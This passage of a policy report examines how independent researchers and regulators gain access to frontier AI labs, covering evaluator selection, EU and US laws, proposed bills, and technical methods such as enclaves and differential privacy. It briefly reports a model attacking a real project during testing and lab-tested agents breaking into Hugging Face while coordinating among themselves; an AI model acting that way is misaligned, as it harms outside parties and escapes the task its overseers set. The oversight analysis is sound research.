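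Readers of system cards know even less, because labs often leave out the methods of outside tests and sometimes the testers' names, as Brundage and colleagues found. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has therefore begun to examine the cards themselves. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are.

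Labs also have an incentive to select testers who are unlikely to embarrass them, and evaluators who need access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. But there is little direct evidence that labs choose testers this way, and AISI has published unwelcome findings about both leading companies. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 only weeks after AISI reported on Mythos 5. This may look like retaliation, but American restrictions could also explain it, and neither side has given a public reason. Researchers could study this better if labs disclosed whom they had invited, turned down and stopped inviting.

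### Why labs hold back

Labs' main security worries about outside testers are that someone will steal a model's weights, misuse its abilities or learn the confidential methods behind it. With support from Google, Hurel and colleagues examined these risks in three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier labs. They sorted the risks into seven categories and rated how much each kind of access adds to them.

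| Risk | How an outsider's access could cause it |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Copying the weights, or training another model on large numbers of answers |
| Capability reconstruction | Learning enough about the training to build something similar |
| Model manipulation | Changing the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger |
| Safety bypass | Learning how to get around the safeguards |
| Accidental exposure | Leaving sensitive files unprotected |
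| Stolen credentials | A third party uses the evaluator's login |
| Lingering access | The login still works after the project ends |

They rated every kind of access as carrying some risk, with the ability to change a model the most dangerous and ordinary querying and test results among the least. Reading the weights carries a high risk of theft, and seeing the training data carries a high risk that someone will reconstruct the lab's methods.

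The strongest example of a leak through researchers is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of the paper's other examples didn't involve outside evaluators. OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models' abilities by collecting their answers through the API, as a customer could. American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to the public.

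Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their ratings are only indicative. The examples suggest that labs already accept similar risks from people they need for business. They don't prove that evaluators are safer than employees or customers, since so few evaluators have had deep access.

The argument about misuse is stronger. Evaluators often need a model without its safeguards to find out what it could do if someone removed them. During AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model tried to attack a real project, which shows both the value and the danger of such testing. Anthropic responded by pausing some outside cyber evaluations and tightening its controls. Pausing temporarily to fix the test environment is reasonable, but an indefinite pause would remove the kind of test that found the problem.

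Labs also have practical reasons to limit outside access. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise sensitive work, often just before a launch, and a longer test may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators, as companies in other industries do.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that labs should match security measures to the type of access instead of imposing blanket restrictions. Labs currently decide case by case, and some security researchers with special access don't know exactly what kind they have.

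### Testing without an invitation

Researchers working without a lab's invitation may have to break its rules, because labs commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, and testing a safeguard means trying to bypass it. They risk being banned. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

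American law gives outside researchers limited protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it isn't clear how far the policy covers research into problems such as bias. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the law against breaking digital locks. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

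In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour from both lawsuits and bans. Besides legal protection, they wanted independent reviewers to have a say in who gets research access, so that a company couldn't shut out its critics.

Several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, already protected some people who reported security holes through their bug bounty programmes, which pay for such reports. But this protection mainly covered conventional security research, and a company that decides for itself who acted in good faith can withhold it from a critic.

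Progress since then has been limited. In April 2026 OpenAI launched a bounty for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards, a kind of attack that customers can't normally attempt. Such bounties cover only the targets the company chooses, so this one wouldn't protect someone studying, for example, whether a chatbot encourages delusions.

OpenAI's credit programme doesn't provide a safe harbour either. The company supports "responsible research related to the safety of AI systems", but researchers must still follow its usage policies. Researchers who think OpenAI warned or suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre, but OpenAI itself decides the appeal.

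Hurel and colleagues recommend including safe-harbour clauses in evaluators' contracts, but these clauses wouldn't protect researchers who have no contract. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling on developers and policymakers to create safe harbours for good-faith research, provided researchers follow established good practice.

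## Which laws make AI labs open up, and to whom?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. From January 2027, researchers will be able to request data about ChatGPT as they already can about TikTok or Google Search. According to Slaughter and May (2026), the designation is the first to apply the DSA's strictest rules to a generative AI service.

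Most other laws that open up AI labs make the labs publish documents, report to a government or admit evaluators, but don't give independent researchers access.

| Law | Who gets in | What they can see | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, public-data route | Independent researchers | Data visible to anyone on ChatGPT | January 2027 |
| DSA, internal-data route | Vetted researchers | Non-public data about systemic risks | January 2027 |
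| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Technical documents and the model itself | August 2026 for the Commission's powers |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the lab selects | Models, some with few safeguards | Applies only to labs that signed |
| California's SB 53 | The public, and a state agency | Published safety plans; confidential incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public, and a state agency | Published safety plans; incident reports | January 2027 |
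| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act | Researchers | Information about online safety | Once ministers make regulations |

### How much of ChatGPT is covered?

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). But *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that this figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function. In many conversations, ChatGPT answers from what the model learned in training, without searching the web.

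Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT how to lose weight quickly. If ChatGPT looks up web pages before it answers, it is acting as a search engine. If it answers without searching, OpenAI could argue that the conversation isn't part of the designated service and that researchers have no right to data about it, even though the risk to the teenager is the same.

The Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that the search function is covered but that the chat function has not been designated in its own right. They think chat could still count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. They add that the underlying model's design affects the answers people get when they search, so OpenAI has to examine the model too when it assesses search.

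Vermeulen and Lemoine work for AWO, a consultancy, and had explored ways to designate ChatGPT three years earlier, so their broad reading is unsurprising. A court might prefer a narrower one. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and legislators wrote that definition before chatbots became popular. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (February 2026) argued for designation but acknowledged that no court had yet applied that definition to generative AI.

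So researchers can count on access to data about search. For ordinary chat they have a reasonable argument, but OpenAI may contest it.

The designation also covers only one lab's product. No other stand-alone chatbot, including Anthropic's Claude, is on the Commission's list. The DSA applies to some AI features, such as AI Overviews in Google Search and the Grok chatbot on X, because they are part of services already designated. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026.

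### Public data and private conversations

The public-data route works for social media because millions of people can see the same post. ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, and nobody else can see it. Researchers could ask for conversations users have shared through public links, or for descriptions of custom chatbots users have published. But people rarely share conversations about their debts or their health, so a study of shared conversations would miss many important ones.

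Researchers could instead produce their own data by sending ChatGPT thousands of questions from test accounts, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from extracting output automatically. The Commission's decision on X protects the scraping of public data, but it isn't clear whether an answer written for a single account is public. If it is, researchers could run large tests of ChatGPT without fear of a lawsuit over OpenAI's terms. These tests still wouldn't show what ChatGPT's users ask it.

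The public will also get some new information. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, and it will have to keep a public archive of them that lists the advertiser, the dates, the targeting and the number of people reached. It must also publish its risk assessments, after removing confidential details. Companies publish these with the first yearly audit, so OpenAI's may not appear until early 2028.

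### What vetted researchers could request

Seeking internal data is much more promising. The Commission's examples of internal platform data include individual users' histories and the results of experiments with new features, and ChatGPT has obvious equivalents of both.

| Question | Data to request | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Which news sites does ChatGPT rely on before an election? | Records of the pages it retrieved, ranked and cited | OpenAI may call its ranking method a trade secret |
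| What does it tell people in a mental health crisis? | Conversations without names or identifying details; records of when safeguards stepped in | Privacy, and the dispute about chat without search |
| Does a new feature make people rely on it more? | Results of OpenAI's own experiments | Researchers may not know that an experiment took place |
| Do adverts change its answers? | Answers to similar questions with and without adverts, and the data used to select the adverts | Advertisers' confidential information |

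Researchers probably couldn't use this route to examine the model's weights or activations, because it covers data and not the system itself. The DSA lets the Commission and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, require OpenAI to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them, but doesn't give researchers the same power.

Coimisiún na Meán also does the vetting, because OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. This is hard to reconcile with Weller's statement, twelve days later, that regulators had approved no requests. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data.

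### Britain's unused power

Britain could create a similar right without passing another Act. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require online services to give independent researchers information about online safety. The Act leaves most of the important details to those regulations, including who qualifies and how to enforce the right. Until ministers make them, researchers cannot request information under the Act. Boutopoulou was still urging Britain to improve researchers' access to data in 2026.

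The power covers services regulated under Britain's Online Safety Act, which are mainly search engines and services where users share content. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that an AI tool that searches several websites can count as a search service. Britain could therefore face the same question as the EU about conversations in which a chatbot doesn't search. It could avoid this by naming chatbots in the regulations, if the Act's definitions allow it.

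### The AI Act lets the Commission in

The EU's AI Act gives deeper access than the DSA, but to far fewer people. It regulates general-purpose models directly, whether or not they are part of a search engine, and has extra rules for models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term more narrowly than the DSA does, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

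Companies must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and give it to the Commission on request. The public gets only a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the company must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself when documents aren't enough to establish whether a company has complied, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

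This is a stronger power than any evaluator has under a voluntary agreement. Labs could argue about how much access an evaluation needs, but they couldn't refuse further evaluations because they disliked the last report.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Commission. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, it can send the Commission a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a company. But the panel can't enter a lab or query an unreleased model on its own authority. Researchers outside the panel can report a serious flaw to its members but can't require them to act.

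The experts also can't publish everything they find, because Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. This could prevent an academic from writing a paper about a model they examined for the Commission, even if they examined it more thoroughly than any outsider had before.

| Date | What applies to general-purpose models |
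|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to demand access and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |

The amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change these dates. The Commission has therefore had its full powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them.

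The Act's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the EU market. They may not cover a model that a lab offers only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, even if it is more dangerous than anything on sale in Europe. This gap matters more as labs restrict access to their best models.

### The code of practice and outside evaluators

The requirement that labs use outside evaluators comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, not from the AI Act itself. The Commission published the code in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

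Signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. They may also skip it if they can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days. In that case they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

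The second exception is reasonable, since few organisations can do this work, but a lab could abuse it by setting qualifications that nobody meets. Under the code, labs are to give evaluators appropriate access, but it doesn't define "appropriate", which Charnock and colleagues tried to do with their three levels.

Once a model is released, the code comes close to requiring labs to give outside researchers access. Labs must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

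The code also contains a safe harbour. Labs may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not misuse users' data, endanger public safety or deliberately disrupt the service. The lab can delay publication for at most 30 working days after it learns of the findings, or longer in unusual cases, such as when publication would seriously increase the risk.

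These terms are much better than the ones OpenAI gave METR for its evaluation of GPT-5, when the company's staff had to approve the report. But the lab chooses the evaluators, and a rejected applicant has nobody to appeal to. The Commission could check how labs choose, but a researcher can't sue a lab under the code the way DRI sued X under the DSA.

### What American states make labs publish

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some disasters. State lawmakers turned to transparency, partly because of the controversy over the bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on safety plans and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes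 too fast for detailed rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and explains how far outside evaluators were involved.

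Companies may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, so readers at least learn that something is missing, and they must keep the full version for five years. But unlike FOI requesters, outsiders can't ask a judge or regulator to check the reasons for removing information.

Researchers can check a company's actions against its published plans. If a lab promises to run certain tests before every release and its report omits one, anyone can notice. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so a researcher who finds a false claim has to persuade that office to act.

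Under California's SB 53, the most revealing material goes only to the state. Labs must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption covers the whole report, so officials don't have to consider releasing part of it.

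From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents that leaves out the companies' names. So few companies develop frontier models that the summary may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous. For example, a detailed account of a model that attacked another company's software would suggest which lab was responsible.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers and publish yearly reports. The incident reports will be hard to obtain through public records requests because New York's records law exempts trade secrets and information whose disclosure would seriously harm a company's competitive position.

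There are good reasons for the secrecy. A company may report more frankly if competitors won't read the report, and an account of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. But these reasons don't last forever, and California could have released each report, with redactions, once the company had fixed the problem.

### Reaching labs through their regulators

Where no law keeps a lab's filings confidential, researchers can use freedom of information requests to get them from the regulator, along with minutes of meetings with the lab and officials' own notes.

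In September 2025 two journalists tried this with Coimisiún na Meán. Its executives had met OpenAI on 7 April that year, and the meeting appeared in Ireland's public register of lobbying. One journalist asked for the minutes and briefing notes, and the other asked for all records of the meeting, including correspondence and presentations. Coimisiún na Meán's *FOI Disclosure Log Q3 2025* (2025) shows that it partly granted both on 14 October, after 30 and 26 working days. The log doesn't list what Coimisiún na Meán released or its reasons for withholding the rest.

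It is a modest success, but it came more than a year before OpenAI had to give any researcher data under the DSA, and neither journalist needed to be vetted. The lobbying register was essential because it showed that the meeting had happened and when.

Coimisiún na Meán should now hold much more material about OpenAI, since it helps supervise ChatGPT. Irish law protects commercially sensitive and confidential information, but officials must usually weigh that protection against the public interest.

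The same approach can work elsewhere, with different obstacles.

| Public body | What it may hold about labs | Main obstacle to a request |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Technical documents, incident reports, evaluation results | Exceptions for commercial interests and investigations |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Agreements with labs, test results, emails | Exemptions for commercial interests, confidential information and national security |
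| America's CAISI | Agreements with labs, test results | The exemption for confidential business information |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | SB 53's complete exemption |

The EU has its own law on access to documents held by its institutions. EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that its files on competition cases are confidential, and it could argue for the same presumption about its files on AI labs. But the EU's highest court refused to presume that drug companies' trial reports are confidential. A requester could use that ruling to argue that the Commission has to examine an AI lab's test report page by page.

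In the United States, the voluntary testing agreements may make freedom-of-information requests harder, because a lab can ask for a promise of confidentiality before it shares any information. Under the *Argus Leader* ruling, that promise strengthens the agency's case for withholding the information.

### Four proposals in Washington

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI proposed by members of Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published in October.

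| Proposal | Who examines the lab | Safeguards for independence | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a government licence | Rules on funding and conflicts of interest (July text) | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The government, not the verifier, approves each release | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators working inside the lab | They work for the state | Commerce Secretary |
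| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | No licence or official standards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

The FRONTIER Act's July text describes in detail how access for auditors could work, with two kinds of outside check. Large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plan. The largest must also hire a verifier to judge whether the plan and their other precautions are good enough. The second check matters more, because a company could pass the first by perfectly following a weak plan.

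The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the company to give verifiers timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The company may impose security measures, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. If it limits access in any important way, the verifier must describe the limit in its report. A regulator could then see whether a clean result came from a thorough inspection or a restricted one.

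The company still chooses and pays its auditors and verifiers, but the bill includes rules meant to limit the harm this does. An auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. Verifiers get a licence only if they prove they are independent of the AI industry. They can lose it if a model they approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless they had warned about the problem and the company ignored their advice. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

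The public would see far less than the verifier. The company would have to publish the yearly audit with a summary, but could redact trade secrets and security details. The regulator would have to restrict incident reports to officials who need them, much as in California. Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

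The July version would also have stopped states from adding new requirements on these subjects. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that critics attacked for overriding state law. Trahan's later revision no longer overrides stronger state laws.

Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government employees would test models before a company released them or used them internally, which avoids the problem of labs paying their own auditors. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Its sponsors released an outline in November and were still asking experts for comments, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

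Government evaluators are not independent of politics, however. A president could pressure them to approve a favoured company's model or to find fault with a critic's. The government can also intervene suddenly, as it did with the June order that led Anthropic to cut off every user of Fable 5. Private verifiers can check the government's work in a way that its own staff can't, so using both would be safer than using either alone.

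Anthropic's draft has the weakest rules on independence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, cites Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who warns that auditors without standards would compete to be the cheapest and least bothersome. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first, but says the draft has good rules on security and on models that escape their developers' control.

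Anthropic's experience with the Commerce Department gives it some reason to want courts to review orders to block a model, but that doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

None of these proposals seems to give independent researchers much access. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives them none of their own, and Hashim and colleagues don't mention any in their comparison of the three bills. A university team wanting to test a lab's model would still need an invitation or a subcontract from a verifier. It could read the redacted reports but couldn't request the data behind them.

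Any new access would also arrive slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. FRONTIER's verifiers could take at least as long to start work, because the July text gives the regulator 180 days to write licensing rules and the largest companies a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Meanwhile, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. That agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

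The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

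## Which technical arrangements allow inspection without leaking secrets or private data?

Most of these laws and bills let a company withhold some material to protect trade secrets or private data. Whether it needs to do so depends partly on technology, because researchers can often test a model or analyse a dataset without getting a copy.

### Research APIs with extra signals

A lab can offer researchers an API that returns the model's answers along with internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word. The weights stay on the lab's computers. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) makes recommendations for such an API, based on interviews with AI researchers and a review of the access that earlier studies had used. It found that the access researchers need varies greatly between research areas, so a lab could turn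 on only the signals that a project needs.

An API can still leak a lab's secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use API access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities.

The evaluator's secrets can leak too. The lab receives every test question in readable form, and a model that has trained on the questions may get an inflated score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. An API also gives the evaluator no proof of which model is answering.

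### Supervised work at the lab

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the agents over six days at OpenAI, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

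The outside researchers saw far more than they could have seen through an API. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used to coordinate. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, which didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. The investigators could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems or query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. They wrote that they had noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

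The visit was planned for two days but grew to six, as OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data. They revised their report substantially each time, so a two-day visit would have produced a much weaker account. Even six days was too short to read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they used roughly $400,000 of free API credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

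### Secure research environments

Statistics offices use secure research environments, one of the "five safes", to let researchers work with individual records without taking them away. Meta and TikTok require similar environments for their research tools.

A company that runs the research environment itself may be able to watch a critical study as it develops, so a university or public body would be a better host. Privacy measures can also hide gaps in the data. Bekavac and Mayer found that Meta's tool replaces each post's normal identification number and doesn't let researchers look up a post by its web address. This helps protect the people who posted, but makes it harder to tell whether a particular post is missing.

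For access to AI models, Hurel and colleagues recommend giving outsiders only the permissions and data they need, and only for a limited time.

### Sending code to the data

Researchers can also analyse data without seeing it. They write a program, the company runs it on the real data, and they receive only the results. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this, tested the method with the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand.

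*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a pilot at Dailymotion, a French video site, in which researchers examined whether the site's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to develop their code on. The researchers submitted their code with an explanation, and Dailymotion approved it. The results showed that the algorithm didn't disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

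LinkedIn made about 70 million rows available in the same way, according to OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software. Each row described the top post in someone's feed during one session. The pilot involved only four outside researchers across the two companies, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website.

The method protects users well but gives the company a lot of power over the research. At the highest security setting, the company's employees read every line of code before it runs, as OpenMined explains. So they learn what the researchers are looking for and can refuse to run the code. Dailymotion's approval is weak evidence of how a company would react to a more threatening question. Researchers who can't look at the records may also miss an obvious fault, such as a month with no data. Beers and Toner add that a company could game an audit by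 deleting logs or replacing the audited model with an unaudited one. They say future versions of the software could check for this.

### Proving which model ran

An enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. It lets a lab and an evaluator run a test together without showing each other their secrets. In the method that Trask and colleagues describe, the test works like this:

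1. One side rents a cloud computer whose chips encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
2. The chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the software changes, and signs it with a secret key that only the chip holds.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect.
4. The lab uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted test questions.
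5. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, and releases the results they agreed on.

In an early trial, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplied biology questions. The test took less than two hours once everything was in place, but anyone can download GPT-2 and the questions were also public, so neither side had any secrets at risk. This test is too weak to support Beers and Toner's conclusion from the pilots that labs could no longer use privacy, security or intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outsiders.

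Trask and colleagues came much closer in November 2026, when they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions about dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests, supplied the questions. Staff at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, judged the answers. Google couldn't see the questions, and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions.

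AVERI still had to trust Google a great deal. Google owned both the model and the cloud computer, and its services verified the signed hash. Some of its code for running the model was also secret, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. An independent cloud provider and verifier would make the proof stronger, but both sides would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The test also used a small model on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code reviews are now the main source of delay.

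An enclave test proves which model the evaluator tested, but not which one customers use. To prove that as well, the lab would have to run its public service in enclaves and let people compare the hashes. *Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out a protocol along these lines. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. Comparing hashes would have revealed the change, but not whether it mattered. The lab would also need to include its safety filters and standing instructions in the hash, since changing either can make the same model behave differently.

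Researchers can check for a swapped model without special hardware by comparing a service's answers with those of the model the provider claims to use. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that one such study found 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original. That doesn't prove fraud, because a provider can change a model's settings for legitimate reasons. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to allow for such settings and detect a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. But the method requires access to the claimed model for comparison, so outsiders can't use it on a lab's closed models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites research that found that software tests don't reliably detect subtle swaps.

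### Adding noise to protect individuals

Even totals can reveal private information. If a researcher counts the conversations about a disease before and after one person leaves the dataset, the difference shows whether that person discussed the disease. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each result.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the formal definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one record, and let M be the method that produces the published result. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

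Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the privacy. The other number, δ (delta), allows for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, and is zero in the simplest method. Protecting a person rather than a single conversation requires defining a "record" as everything one user contributed. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, removing a user can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

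Suppose a lab counts conversations about a topic, and each user can add up to 20 to the count. The simplest method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The distribution's scale is the most one user can add divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 20 / 0.5 = 40, and the standard deviation is 40 × √2, or about 57.

| True count | Standard deviation as a share of the count | Range that contains 95% of published results |
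|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 9,880 to 10,120 |
| 12 | 471% | −108 to 132 |

The noise hardly affects the larger count but makes the smaller one useless. This is a serious problem for safety research, where even 12 conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide would matter a lot.

Counting people instead of conversations can reduce the noise, because each person can add only one to the count. The noise scale falls to 1 / 0.5 = 2. If the 12 conversations came from 12 people, the published count would be between 6 and 18 about 95% of the time. The researcher would no longer know how many such conversations each person had.

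Each additional question also uses up some privacy, because a researcher could average the noise away by asking the same question many times. Data holders therefore set a privacy budget, as LinkedIn did for each researcher in its pilot. If ten questions share a total ε of 0.5, each gets 0.05 and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 566. A company can make the data useless without refusing any request by setting a very small budget.

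Labs already study summaries of their users' conversations. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations and describes each group, but its privacy protections are rules of thumb with no mathematical guarantee, according to *Urania* (2025). Urania is a similar system that provides such a guarantee, called differential privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) used Urania to study requests to Google's image generator, Nano Banana, without anyone reading individual conversations.

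### Noise and mistakes in Facebook's data

The Facebook URLs dataset, which Facebook shared through Social Science One, covers links posted on Facebook and counts how often different groups of users viewed, clicked or shared each one. Facebook added noise to the counts to protect users' privacy. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that such noise can make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reversed. They developed corrections, but the corrected results have wider margins of error.

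The noise made figures for low-traffic websites too unreliable to be of much use, so *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) started with the top 1% of websites, which received more than 77% of American views. That works for a study of popular news sites but not for one of small local or extremist sites.

The dataset also left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares. The cut-off was approximate because Facebook first added noise with a scale of 5 to the number of shares, according to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020).

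Facebook mistakenly left out the half of American users who had no detectable political leaning. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) compared the faulty and corrected data with figures from Nielsen, an audience research company.

| Source, December 2018 | Share of clicks that went to fake news |
|---|---|
| Nielsen | 2.5% |
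| Facebook's faulty data | 10% |
| Facebook's corrected data | 7% |

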